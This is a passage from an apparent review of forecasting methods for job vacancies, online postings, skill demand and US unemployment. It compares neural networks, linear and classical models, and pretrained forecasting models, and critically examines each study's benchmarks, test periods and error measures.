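Kim's test on US job openings could not separate the effect of the neural network from the effect of its inputs. Studies of other vacancy data offer better evidence. Most of the gains they report come from data that are available before the official figures. Neural networks look strongest on large collections of series, although their lead there depends on the error measure.

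### Earnings calls and the euro area vacancy rate

The official euro area vacancy rate comes out about two months after each quarter ends. Consolo and colleagues looked for an earlier signal in earnings calls, in which the managers of listed companies discuss their results with investors and analysts. They counted the sentences containing at least one of 16 phrases, such as "labor shortage" and "wage pressure", in about 38,000 calls by euro area companies, roughly 600 a quarter.

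The count is crude, since a manager who reports "no labor shortages" adds as much to it as one who reports a shortage. It still has a correlation of about 0.9 with the vacancy rate, but this is weak evidence that it can forecast vacancies, because both series rose until 2022 and then fell.

The stronger evidence is a forecasting test covering the first quarter of 2016 to the second quarter of 2025. Their MIDAS regression used a nine-month average of the count as its monthly indicator. The benchmarks were an AR(1) model and one that adds GDP growth. The table gives the MIDAS model's mean squared error divided by the benchmark's. Each range covers three versions of the forecast, which use calls up to the first, second or third month of the quarter after the last known vacancy rate.

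| Benchmark | Test period | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 2016–2025 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.97–1.05 | 0.99–1.12 | 1.00–1.10 |
| GDP model | 2016–2025 | 0.74–0.77 | 0.96–1.04 | 1.02–1.16 | 1.06–1.17 |
| AR(1) | 2021–2025 | 0.79–0.88 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.67–0.69 |
| GDP model | 2021–2025 | 0.81–0.90 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.72–0.74 |

Over the full period, using the earnings calls was not clearly more accurate than using the AR(1) model. The only large improvement was over the GDP model at the one-quarter horizon, because that model was a weak benchmark. Its mean squared error was about a third higher than the AR(1) model's (calculated by dividing one ratio by the other), probably because GDP swung so sharply in 2020.

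From 2021, the ratios of squared errors against the AR(1) model run from 0.67 to 0.88, so the RMSE was only 6% to 18% lower. Six of the twelve differences are significant, apparently at the 10% level, and all six are at horizons of one to three quarters. The largest gains, at four quarters, are not significant, nor is any difference from the GDP model. The later period has only 18 quarters and is dominated by one surge in vacancies and one decline.

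The MIDAS model differs from the AR(1) model mainly in its use of the calls, so the improvement after 2021 comes from newer data, not from a more flexible algorithm. Consolo and colleagues did not report a no-change forecast, so their test does not show whether either model would have beaten one.

### Surveys of labour shortages

In a second test, Consolo and colleagues put the earnings-call count and the unemployment rate into a Bayesian VAR and added one of four groups of indicators:

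- economic sentiment
- purchasing managers' reports on employment and output
- retail turnover
- surveys asking firms whether a shortage of labour limits their production.

The study uses the latest vintage of the data throughout, although it describes revisions to the vacancy rate as sizable. Call transcripts are not revised, so using real-time data might have made the calls look more useful relative to past vacancy rates.

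From 2021, the model with the labour-shortage surveys was the most accurate at every horizon. One quarter ahead, its mean squared error was 8% to 17% lower than the other three models', a difference that could be due to chance. Two to four quarters ahead, it was 30% to 41% lower, which was significant at the 10% level or better. With data up to the third month of the quarter, the model's RMSE was about 0.10 percentage points for the current quarter's vacancy rate and 0.36 points for the rate four quarters ahead.

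Over the full test period, none of these differences was significant. For the current quarter, the labour-shortage model's mean squared error was 14% higher than the sentiment model's and 17% higher than that of the model with purchasing managers' reports. Consolo and colleagues chose the labour-shortage surveys largely because they did so well after 2021, then used the same quarters to measure what each input contributed.

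Removing unemployment from the model lowered the mean squared error by 8% one quarter ahead and by 14% to 17% at longer horizons, though only the one-quarter difference was statistically significant. The surveys apparently already contained any useful information in the unemployment series, so including it increased estimation error.

The earnings calls looked valuable when the benchmark was an AR(1) model, but they also added little once the model included the surveys. According to the paper's appendix, in the period after 2021 adding the calls reduced the mean squared error by 1.4% at the one-quarter horizon (the main text gives 3%) and increased it by 5% to 7% at longer horizons. Over the full period, adding them increased the error by about 10% at every horizon.

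A smaller model, with only the earnings calls and the labour-shortage survey for manufacturing, did about as well as the full one. Its mean squared errors after 2021 were 15% to 26% below those of the equivalent model for services. Consolo and colleagues also tried replacing the calls with online postings from Indeed. The model with the calls followed the 2022 peak and later decline more closely, but the comparison consists of charts of a few episodes. Consolo and colleagues call this comparison tentative because the postings data begin only in 2018.

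### Estimating official vacancies from postings

Raw posting counts are a poor substitute for a vacancy survey. In the earlier US example, a regression on Indeed postings had a larger error over twelve months than a no-change forecast. In *An algorithm for predicting job vacancies using online job postings in Australia*, Evans, Mason and colleagues (2023) tried to predict vacancies more accurately from the same kind of data. They used about 8.5 million advertisements that the job search engine Adzuna had gathered from its own site and thousands of other sources.

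Between 2018 and 2022, the correlation between Adzuna's posting counts and official Australian vacancies was only 0.65. The counts fell in 2019, when official vacancies did not, and recovered more slowly after May 2020.

Some changes in the counts of online advertisements have nothing to do with hiring. Recruiters post the same job on several sites, and a large site may start to block others from copying its advertisements. Adzuna also deletes each advertisement after 60 days. If the employer is still advertising the job, Adzuna may collect the advertisement again and count it as new.

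Evans and colleagues' method reduces the influence of the largest sites, where such problems are most likely:

1. Count each source's new postings in the six weeks before each of two consecutive survey dates.
2. Keep the sources with at least 100 postings in both periods, and calculate each one's percentage change.
3. Move the most extreme changes to a cut-off, such as the 10th or 90th percentile.
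4. Average the changes, giving every source the same weight.

Suppose a large job site drops from 50,000 postings to 40,000 because it lost access to another site's advertisements. Three small sources rise from 200 to 210, from 400 to 432 and from 1,000 to 1,020. The total count falls by 19%, but the equally weighted average of the four percentage changes, before any cut-off, is a fall of only 1.25%.

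In the four quarters that Evans and colleagues used to design the method, small sources predicted the official change as well as large ones did, provided they had at least 100 postings, which supports giving sources equal weight. The test then covered the 18 quarters from May 2018 to August 2022. The method's estimates were available six weeks before the official figures and were significantly more accurate than the change in the total count.

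The improvement came from a robust average that is simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. But the total count is a weak benchmark, and beating it does not show that postings improve on a forecast from past vacancies. Australian conditions also favoured postings. Official vacancies rose from 124,500 in May 2020 to 475,000 in August 2022, while the survey's standard error was about 3% of the total, similar to that in JOLTS. Changes that large are easier to detect than the recent monthly changes in US openings.

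Equal weighting cannot correct for a general shift towards online recruitment, which raises postings at most sources even if vacancies stay the same. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *How useful are leading labour market indicators at forecasting the unemployment rate* (2025), the official Australian count includes jobs for which the employer has taken any recruitment action. The ANZ–Indeed measure covers only online postings on Indeed and Workforce Australia.

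Jobs and Skills Australia's *Total New Vacancies experimental series* (2024) provides quarterly estimates of new vacancies by occupation. The agency produces them by adjusting its count of online advertisements, using a survey of how employers recruit. The estimates measure the flow of new vacancies, so they are not a forecast of the official stock.

### Correcting for jobs that never appear online

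Postings are also unevenly spread across the economy. Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica (2026), in *Forecasting New Employment Using Nonrepresentative Online Job Advertisements*, compared 21.4 million Italian postings from 2013 to 2018 with official survey data on newly hired employees. There were about five times as many postings as new hires overall, and 26 times as many in information and communication.

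One study divided the labour market into cells by occupation, region, sector and quarter, and 62% of the cells had no online postings. To correct for vacancies that aren't advertised online, it estimated two equations together, one for whether a cell has any postings and one for how many it has. The first equation also includes regional measures of internet use, such as the share of people who bank online, which help to distinguish regions with few vacancies from regions where employers seldom advertise online. In one version, the corrected total was within 7% of the number of new hires.

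Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica then used the corrected series to forecast the number of recent job starters, people who began a job within the previous three months. This number is closer to a measure of hires than of vacancies. Their forecasting model assumes a stable long-run relation between job starters and corrected postings. When the two departed from that relation, a change in job starters closed about 60% of the gap in the next quarter. The table compares their forecasts, in thousands of people, with those of two classical models.

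| | 2018 Q3 | 2018 Q4 | 2019 Q1 | 2019 Q2 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual job starters | 745.7 | 707.8 | 768.3 | 805.3 | – |
| Corrected postings model | 774.7 | 736.7 | 779.9 | 810.4 | 21.4 |
| Exponential smoothing | 792.7 | 801.7 | 810.8 | 819.9 | 57.1 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 809.9 | 811.5 | 793.2 | 837.1 | 64.2 |

The postings model's average percentage error was 62% lower than exponential smoothing's and 67% lower than seasonal ARIMA's. The paper incorrectly gives these reductions as 165% and 200%. The gains are large, but they are based on only four quarters, all forecast from the same starting point, which is far too few for a significance test. The last quarter of 2018 accounts for about two thirds of each classical model's squared error. The smoothing model had no seasonal term, so it could not have predicted a seasonal dip.

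The paper reports no forecasts from uncorrected postings either, so this test cannot show that the correction makes postings better predictors, although it clearly makes them more representative. Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica could not extend the forecasts to other countries because since 2023 the public European postings database has omitted the dates needed to assign advertisements to quarters.

*Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) corrects biased transaction data with a different method, density ratio estimation, to produce early estimates of Japanese labour statistics. It notes that official preliminary figures often have substantial errors too. An early estimate can therefore be useful even if it is not very accurate, as long as users know how large its errors usually are.

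### Thousands of series on skills and occupations

Researchers can also use job advertisements to track demand for individual skills, which gives neural networks many more series to learn from than the single national total in Kim's study.

Some researchers forecast shares of advertisements instead of counts. *Practical Skills Demand Forecasting via Representation Learning of Temporal Dynamics* (2022) multiplies the share of an occupation's advertisements that mention a skill by the occupation's national share. If 20% of an occupation's advertisements mention a skill and the occupation's national share is 2%, the skill share is 0.4%. If a website doubles its coverage of an occupation, the count doubles but the share may stay the same. Skill shares can also be added across occupations.

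*Job-SDF* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of monthly counts from millions of Chinese job advertisements. It covers 2,324 skills, 52 occupations, 521 companies and seven regions from January 2021 to December 2023. Pairing skills with occupations gives about 121,000 series, and pairing them with companies gives 1.2 million. Many of these series are zero in most months.

In the main test, the models used six months of data to forecast the next three, and the test period was the last six months of 2023. The table shows results for skills in 14 broad occupational groups. The mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are in advertisements per month. SMAPE is a percentage error that divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

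| Model | MAE | RMSE | Average RMSE in repeated runs | SMAPE, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 20.3 | 256.9 | – | 35.7 |
| Prophet (trend and seasonal components) | 29.2 | 356.7 | – | 41.2 |
| LSTM | 19.1 | 194.7 | 308.6 | 41.4 |
| SegRNN (recurrent network that reads segments) | 12.3 | 108.3 | 154.0 | 39.8 |
| Transformer (weighs all input months together) | 22.1 | 215.1 | 318.2 | 55.6 |
| PatchTST (Transformer that reads segments) | 14.9 | 141.1 | 204.6 | 34.7 |
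| FiLM (filters out noise before forecasting) | 13.0 | 117.2 | 173.2 | 39.5 |
| DLinear (linear) | 16.6 | 154.9 | 211.0 | 41.8 |

The best neural network's RMSE was 58% lower than ARIMA's. Its MAE was 39% lower, and 22% lower for the 52 detailed occupations. But ARIMA had a lower SMAPE than every other model in the table except PatchTST, and its SMAPE was the lowest or second-lowest at all five levels of detail in the main comparison.

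The measures give different results because a few skills appear in thousands of advertisements and most appear in very few. The common skills dominate the RMSE. The rare ones distort SMAPE, since any positive forecast for a skill with no advertisements scores 200%, the worst possible result, even if the forecast is 0.01. ARIMA can forecast exactly zero for a series that has always been zero, but a network trained on many series at once seldom does, so SMAPE probably makes ARIMA look better than it is.

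A fourth measure in the benchmark divides the error by the size of the forecasts instead of the actual values. If the actual count is 100, a forecast of 140 scores 0.29 and a forecast of 60 scores 0.67, although both miss by 40. The measure therefore favours forecasts that are too high, so FiLM's good results on it are weak evidence of accuracy.

### Pooling, flexibility and repeated runs

DLinear splits a series into a trend and a remainder and applies a linear regression to each. It achieved 69% of SegRNN's reduction in RMSE relative to ARIMA, so most of the improvement did not require a nonlinear model. Pooling the series may explain much of the improvement, because DLinear in its usual form uses the same coefficients for every series, whereas ARIMA fits each series separately.

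The comparison by company leads to the same conclusion. DLinear's RMSE was 18.9, against 19.1 for PatchTST, 15.9 for FiLM and 38.9 for ARIMA. Training took 39 minutes for DLinear, about 24 hours for FiLM and 43 hours for PatchTST.

Chen and colleagues repeated the neural experiments with four random seeds, and the average errors were much higher than in the main table. The LSTM's RMSE rose from 195 to 309, above ARIMA's 257. SegRNN's RMSE rose to 154, still 40% below ARIMA's. Chen and colleagues did not report repeated results for ARIMA or Prophet, so these comparisons with ARIMA combine two sets of runs.

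The published spreads across those runs do not look like the effect of random seeds. For each of the LSTM, SegRNN, PatchTST, FiLM and DLinear, the RMSE in the main table is 1.10 standard deviations below the average over the repeated runs. In a separate test of networks that also use links between skills, the standard deviation is about 76% of the average for every model and measure. Independent training runs would not produce such constant ratios, so the repeated results give no reliable estimate of how much the choice of seed matters.

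Chen and colleagues also looked at series with a structural break, a lasting change in behaviour that they detected with a statistical test. For the broad occupational groups, SegRNN's mean absolute error on these series was 61.9 advertisements, five times its overall error. But its SMAPE was almost the same on these series (39.2%) as overall (39.8%), which suggests that the series with breaks were mostly larger. For companies, SMAPE rose sharply, from 33% to 57%. These tables omit ARIMA and Prophet, so they cannot show whether neural networks forecast series with breaks better than classical models do.

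The main tables do not include a no-change forecast, which would be an especially useful benchmark for rare skills, those that appear fewer than twice in the training data. Koopa, a network designed for series whose behaviour changes over time, generally had the lowest percentage errors on rare skills, but a forecast of zero every month might do as well.

The test is also short, and the large number of series does not make up for that. Six months allow at most four three-month forecast windows, and these overlap. All the series cover the same 36 months, so a change across the Chinese labour market, or in the websites that supplied the advertisements, could affect thousands of errors at once. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), which tests language models on Indeed postings by sector, has a similar limitation because its test period covers only eight quarters.

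## Results for unemployment and employment

US unemployment data cover several recessions, but tests of forecasting methods still conflict. In tests that end before the pandemic, machine learning mostly does better, and nonlinear models do best at horizons of nine months or more. A test that runs through 2020 found that no method was reliably best. Flexible models have had little advantage over linear ones in forecasting the next month's figure, where the largest gains have come from more timely data.

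There are fewer useful tests for employment than for unemployment, because the LSTNet comparison for ten US industries used interpolated weekly figures that leak future values.

### Nonlinear models before the pandemic

The strongest case for machine learning comes from the 2020 study by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. They compared 46 models for forecasting US industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates. The test period, January 1980 to December 2017, gave 456 forecasts of each series at each of five horizons. They refitted the models each month on all earlier data and retuned them every two years.

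For unemployment, the models predicted the average monthly change over the horizon. The table gives each model's RMSE relative to that of an AR model. The last row gives the AR model's own RMSE in percentage points, converted from figures that appear to be annual rates. The Bayesian criterion set the size of the AR and linear factor models, and five-fold cross-validation tuned the others.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
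|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, past unemployment only | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Kernel ridge, past unemployment only | 0.940 | 0.910 | 0.878 | 0.869 | 0.852 |
| Linear factor model | 0.937 | 0.893 | 0.938 | 0.939 | 0.875 |
| Elastic net on principal components | 0.917 | 0.900 | 0.915 | 0.931 | 0.974 |
| Linear support vector regression with factors | 0.959 | 0.873 | 0.838 | 0.926 | 0.946 |
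| Random forest with factors | 0.932 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.854 | 0.785 |
| Kernel ridge with factors | 0.938 | 0.907 | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.795 |
| RMSE of the AR model, points | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.74 |

The most accurate models in the table at one and three months ahead are linear. Kernel ridge regression with factors was no better than the linear factor model at one month and 2% worse at three, but at twelve months its RMSE was 13% lower than the linear factor model's (about 0.82 percentage points against 0.94). The random forest's advantage over the linear factor model also grew with the horizon, from almost nothing at one month to 9% at twelve and 10% at twenty-four.

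These models all use the same factors, so extra data cannot explain the difference. Nonlinearity also seemed to help when models used only past unemployment. At twelve months, kernel ridge regression was 13% better than the AR model, while ordinary ridge regression was only 1% better. But a random forest with the same inputs was slightly worse than the AR model, so not every kind of nonlinearity helped.

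Linear support vector regression is a partial exception. It ignores small errors and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size rather than their square. At nine months it did almost as well as kernel ridge regression with factors, but it fell well behind at longer horizons.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared 46 models and also estimated how much each feature, such as nonlinearity, changed accuracy on average across models that were otherwise alike. Nonlinearity improved the unemployment forecasts significantly in most cases. Additional tests with neural networks and boosted trees led to similar conclusions.

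### Recessions and uncertain times

More data improved forecasts most in recessions. For recession months, the linear factor model's one-month RMSE was 31% below the AR model's, compared with 6% over the whole test. The random forest with factors had an RMSE 25% below the AR model's, and kernel ridge regression with factors only 8% below. At twelve months, the forest had the largest reduction at 28%, followed by kernel ridge regression at 27% and the linear factor model at 22%.

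Goulet Coulombe and colleagues link the benefits of nonlinear models to economic uncertainty, tight financial conditions and falling house prices at the time of the forecast. They found that nonlinearity helped even more in expansions than in recessions, so recessions are not the main explanation for these models' success.

For all five series together, at horizons of nine months or more, nonlinearity raised out-of-sample R² by about 9 percentage points in average conditions. A one-standard-deviation rise in an index of economic uncertainty added another 18 points. In the last 20 years of the sample, the uncertainty effect was only about 10 points, while tight financial conditions added 20. This pattern could help a forecaster decide when to trust a nonlinear model, but it changed over time and comes from a regression on the full set of forecast errors, which nobody had at the start of the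 test.

The study has three other limits:

- It used a single set of revised data.
- It did not include a no-change forecast.
- The 456 months contain only 38 separate twelve-month periods and five recessions, so the long-horizon results rest on much less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

Results from other countries are weaker. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues repeated the exercise on a large Canadian dataset and found a similar pattern, but with smaller gains from nonlinearity. In the Russian study that allowed for data revisions, recurrent networks did well, but they were compared with a weak structural model.

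### Comparisons with professional forecasters

Several studies report that machine learning beat professional economists. Smalter Hall's *Machine Learning Approaches to Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2018) compared an elastic net, which used 138 monthly series, with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts. The test covered July 1988 to April 2017. The autoregressive (AR) model predicted monthly changes in unemployment. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

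| Horizon | No-change | AR | Blue Chip | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 6 months | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 18 months | 1.49 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 24 months | 1.91 | 1.78 | – | 1.20 |

The elastic net's error was 35% lower than the Blue Chip consensus forecast's at a three-month horizon, 11% lower at twelve months and 4% lower at eighteen. The elastic net is linear, so nonlinearity doesn't explain its lower error. Besides current unemployment, it gave the most weight to manufacturing hours, housing permits and interest rates.

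The Blue Chip professionals were at a disadvantage because, as Smalter Hall notes, the model used some revised figures that did not exist when they made their predictions. The model's gain over the AR model, 26% at three months and 29% at twelve, was also much larger than the gain of about 8% at both horizons from a similar elastic net in the study by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. The test periods and error measures differ, which may account for part of the gap. Smalter Hall does not say which data were used to set the strength of the penalty, so tuning on the test period is another possible explanation.

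The significance tests add little. Smalter Hall used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of errors come from the same distribution, not whether two forecasts are equally accurate. The standard test also assumes independent errors, but the errors of overlapping forecasts are not independent. At nine months, the elastic net (0.42) differed significantly in this test from Blue Chip (0.52) but not from the much less accurate no-change forecast (0.79).

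Smalter Hall also measured how closely each method dated the peaks and troughs in unemployment. At the three-month horizon, the elastic net was off by an average of 0.6 months and Blue Chip by 4.2. At twelve months, the average errors were 6.4 and 11.8 months. These averages appear to cover only five turning points, since all four are multiples of 0.2.

Neural networks have also done well in such comparisons. In *Macroeconomic Indicator Forecasting with Deep Neural Networks*, Cook and Smalter Hall (2017) tested four network designs on US unemployment. All four beat the benchmarks at short horizons. The best was an encoder–decoder, in which one network compresses past data into a summary and another turns the summary into a sequence of forecasts. Cook and Smalter Hall report that it beat the benchmarks, including the Survey of Professional Forecasters, at every horizon up to four quarters.

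Kreiner and Duca (2020), in *Can Machine Learning on Economic Data Better Forecast the Unemployment Rate?*, also report a model that beat the professional survey from 2001 onwards. In Kreiner's (2019) thesis of the same title, a neural network trained on a growing window of data had the lowest errors over 2001–2018, and a lasso regression beat the survey by a smaller margin. Because the lasso is a linear model, its success suggests that part of the gain came from the data. When Kreiner left out one category of data at a time, removing international series reduced accuracy the most.

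Kreiner tried both growing and rolling training windows and reported which did best over the test period. If Kreiner used those results to choose the window, the winning network's reported error is too low, as it is whenever a model is selected by its performance on the test period.

### A test that includes April 2020

Gogas gives the main evidence against a general advantage for machine learning. The models' only inputs were the past twelve months of unemployment, and Gogas fitted each model once, before the test period began in April 2010. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points for the models that predicted the level of unemployment and for three classical methods from the StatsForecast library.

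| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 0.824 | 1.375 | 1.711 | 2.000 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.968 | 1.870 | 2.742 | 2.805 |
| AutoETS (exponential smoothing) | 0.862 | 1.573 | 2.123 | 2.592 |
| AutoTheta (smoothing with a trend) | 0.825 | 1.375 | 1.708 | 2.004 |
| Linear regression | 0.908 | 1.670 | 2.312 | 2.323 |
| Random forest | 0.816 | 1.252 | 1.518 | 1.678 |
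| Gradient boosting | 0.835 | 1.230 | 1.469 | 1.614 |
| Model chosen by cross-validation | 0.901 | 1.654 | 2.312 | 2.323 |

At one month, no method improved on the no-change forecast by more than 1%. Even the random forest's 1% lead may be meaningless, because unemployment jumped from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020. Forecasting 4.5% instead of 4.4% for that month alone would produce a lead of about the same size.

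Both tree methods beat the no-change forecast at horizons of three months or more, with gradient boosting achieving the largest lead, 19% at twelve months. But cross-validation had selected linear models at every horizon, and these were 9% to 35% worse than the no-change forecast.

The significance tests are also inconclusive. For the chosen models, the Diebold–Mariano p-values against no-change are between 0.16 and 0.35. The SPA test over all ten models gives a p-value of 0.12 at twelve months, and all ten stay in the 90% model confidence set at every horizon. Gogas treats the trees' success at long horizons as a hypothesis to test on new data, which seems right because the test has so few separate twelve-month periods.

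Results from MLForecast, the other library in the comparison, suggest that the trees' advantage came from predicting levels rather than changes. Its version of gradient boosting was 8% better than the no-change forecast at twelve months when it predicted levels, but less than 1% better when it predicted changes. Its random forest also did better with levels. A tree that predicts levels pulls its forecasts towards the typical unemployment rates of earlier decades. Unemployment was unusually high in 2010 and unusually low just before the pandemic, so that pull probably helped at both times.

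This test shows that some standard linear models can forecast poorly when a large shock hits, even after good results on six decades of earlier data. It does not contradict the case for nonlinear models with many predictors, because none of its models used other predictors.

### Forecasting the range of outcomes

*Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) forecasts quantiles of the monthly change in the unemployment rate, because a single forecast of next month's rate does not measure the risk of a sharp rise. The 95% quantile, for example, is the value that the change should stay below 95% of the time.

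The usual score for a forecast $q$ of the quantile $\tau$, when the outcome is $y$, is the quantile loss:

$$L_\tau(y, q) = \tau\max(y - q,\, 0) + (1-\tau)\max(q - y,\, 0)$$

Suppose the 95% quantile forecast is a 0.3-percentage-point rise in unemployment. If unemployment rises by 0.5 points, the loss is 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19. If it rises by only 0.1 points, the loss is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. The loss is therefore 19 times as large for an outcome above the forecast as for one equally far below it.

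The study used 130 US series to compare penalised linear models with neural networks of up to two hidden layers, each with at most eight units. It used forecasts for 1980–1999 to choose the settings and tested the models on later months. The benchmark for each quantile forecast was the same quantile of all past monthly changes. At the median, this is close to a no-change forecast because the typical monthly change is close to zero.

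The table shows the reduction in loss over the later months for models whose forecasts varied 20% as much in the training data as those of a model without a penalty. The 20% level is in the middle of the range that worked best on the validation data.

| Quantile | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| 10% | −2.6% | −0.4% |
| 25% | −0.5% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
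| 75% | 10.5% | 9.2% |
| 90% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 95% | 28.7% | 28.2% |

The network had no consistent advantage over the linear model. Both were most useful for the 95% quantile, where they lowered the loss by more than a quarter (about 2.2 standard errors). At the median, the improvement could be due to chance. The economic data therefore helped somewhat to predict large rises in unemployment but added little to the central forecast for an ordinary month.

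The penalty mattered far more than the choice between the network and the linear model. Without it, the network's loss at the median was 50% above the benchmark's, and the linear model's was 13% above. These results don't account for data revisions or differences in release dates, so a forecaster working at the time would probably have done somewhat worse.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also found that nonlinearity adds little at one month, where their nonlinear models and linear factor model had almost the same errors. The nonlinear models made larger gains at nine months and beyond.

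### Timely data and the next unemployment figure

The forecast with the largest gains at the shortest horizon is a linear one. Brave and colleagues built the Chicago Fed's unemployment forecast from 13 indicators that are available before the official rate, including claims for unemployment insurance, internet searches, job postings and the economists' consensus forecast. It works as follows:

1. A method called partial least squares combines the indicators into two factors that best track the rates at which unemployed people leave unemployment and employed people lose or leave jobs.
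2. These two rates give the balancing unemployment rate $u^*$, as in the flow model of Barnichon and Nekarda.
3. A linear regression predicts the monthly change in unemployment from the change in that balancing rate. A Bayesian prior pulls its coefficients towards zero, so if the indicators had no predictive value, the forecast would be close to no change.

The backtest covers January 2018 to March 2026, excluding the last quarter of 2025, when the government shutdown disrupted the data. It simulates nowcasts made one or two days before each official release. Errors are in percentage points.

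| Forecast | Mean absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Economists' consensus | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Chicago Fed, revised data | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Chicago Fed, original vintages where available | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Chicago Fed without the consensus, revised data | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Chicago Fed without the consensus, insurance claims or JOLTS, revised data | 0.27 | 0.98 |

On the original vintages, the Chicago Fed model's RMSE was 72% below the no-change forecast's and 57% below the consensus. Most of this advantage comes from the pandemic, as April 2020 accounts for almost 90% of the no-change forecast's squared error. The model's RMSE was 0.31 over 96 months, so it cannot have missed any month by more than about 3 points and would have predicted most of April's 10.4-point jump in unemployment.

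Much of the model's advantage came from unemployment insurance claims, which are published weekly and surged before the official unemployment rate did. When Brave and colleagues removed the claims, the JOLTS rates and the consensus forecast together, the model was only 13% better than a no-change forecast and 36% worse than the consensus. Many of the newer private indicators begin only in late 2020 or early 2021, so they cannot explain the model's success in spring 2020.

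The model's significant advantage during the pandemic lasted just under two years. In ordinary months it did about as well as the other two forecasts and had little room to do better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the 90% margin of error for a monthly change at about 0.22 points, so sampling error alone would cause an average miss of about 0.11 points, compared with the model's 0.15.

Brave and colleagues also scored the model's full range of predicted outcomes using the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the actual value. The model's average score was about 65% better than that of a normal distribution centred on no change. The advantage since 2020 is about 60%, although that period also includes the pandemic.

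### How the period and benchmark change the result

Whether a linear model beats the no-change forecast depends heavily on the test period. In Smalter Hall's test, which ended in 2017, the AR model's error was 34% lower than the no-change forecast's at three months and 18% lower at twelve. In Gogas's test, AutoARIMA was 36% worse than the no-change forecast at three months and 40% worse at twelve.

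The likely reason is momentum. In most recessions, unemployment rises for many months in a row, so a model that projects part of the latest change forward does well. If a model projects 30% of each month's change forward, then after a rise of 0.3 points it predicts a further rise of 0.09, which adds little error even if unemployment doesn't rise. After April 2020, the same model would have predicted a further rise of 3.1 points, to 17.9%, just as unemployment began to fall. A single error of 6.9 points would be enough to account for all of AutoARIMA's extra squared error across the 185 one-month-ahead forecasts.

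Refitting may also have affected the results. Gogas's models kept their 2010 coefficients, which could not reflect the slow recovery of the 2010s, whereas Goulet Coulombe and colleagues refitted their models every month.

How good a model looks depends on the benchmark, and the same improvement over an AR model can be a large gain over no-change in one period and almost nothing in another. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that kernel ridge regression with factors had a twelve-month error 18% below the AR model's. If the AR model were 18% better than no-change, as in Smalter Hall's test, the kernel model would be about 33% better than no-change. If the AR model were 16% worse than no-change, as linear regression was in Gogas's test, the kernel model would be only about 5% better. These calculations are rough because Smalter Hall used absolute errors and the other two studies used squared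 ones.

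## Testing pretrained forecasting models and language models

The models in the earlier tests learned from the series they forecast or from closely related ones. Developers instead train a pretrained forecasting model once on a large collection of series, such as electricity use, web traffic and retail sales, and forecasters then apply it to new series without changing its coefficients. General language models can also produce a forecast in reply to a written question. Both kinds of model could help with a series as short as job openings, but they are hard to test because their training data may include the outcomes they are supposed to forecast.

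### From a history to a forecast without fitting

Let $\hat\theta$ be the coefficients that a model has after pretraining. Its forecast for the next $H$ months is then

$$(\hat y_{T+1}, \dots, \hat y_{T+H}) = f_{\hat\theta}(y_1, \dots, y_T)$$

The history $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is an input, just as last month's value is an input to an AR model, but it does not change $\hat\theta$. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, describe the usual steps:

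1. The software rescales the history, for example by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so that thousands of openings and percentages look alike to the network.
2. It divides the history into tokens, the units that the network processes. Moirai (from Salesforce) and TimesFM (from Google) use patches, which are runs of consecutive values. The first version of Amazon's Chronos, from March 2024, assigned each value to a numbered bin instead.
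3. A transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each token, turns the tokens into a forecast.
4. The software converts the forecast back to the original units.

*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026. The model has 330 million parameters and uses patches of 32 values, so the 311 months of US job openings would fill nine patches and part of a tenth. It produces nine quantiles for each future month and uses the median as its point forecast.

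Pretraining could ease the shortage of data because the forecaster does not estimate any coefficients from the short series. The training collection also contains far more surges, plateaus and reversals than the history of job openings. The risk is approximation error, because a rule that works well on average for web traffic and electricity may not suit the labour market.

Ebrahim and colleagues measured the benefit of pretraining on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, giving each method only the latest part of each history. With 24 months of data, TimesFM-3 had a mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of 1.046, compared with 1.175 for AutoARIMA and 1.096 for an average of three classical methods. With 48 months, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 0.961, compared with 0.955 for the classical average. Pretraining may therefore help more with a new index of online postings than with JOLTS, which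 has a longer history. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) suggests starting with an AR model, a Bayesian VAR and a pretrained model with fixed coefficients when histories are short.

### Employment and unemployment in FRED-MD

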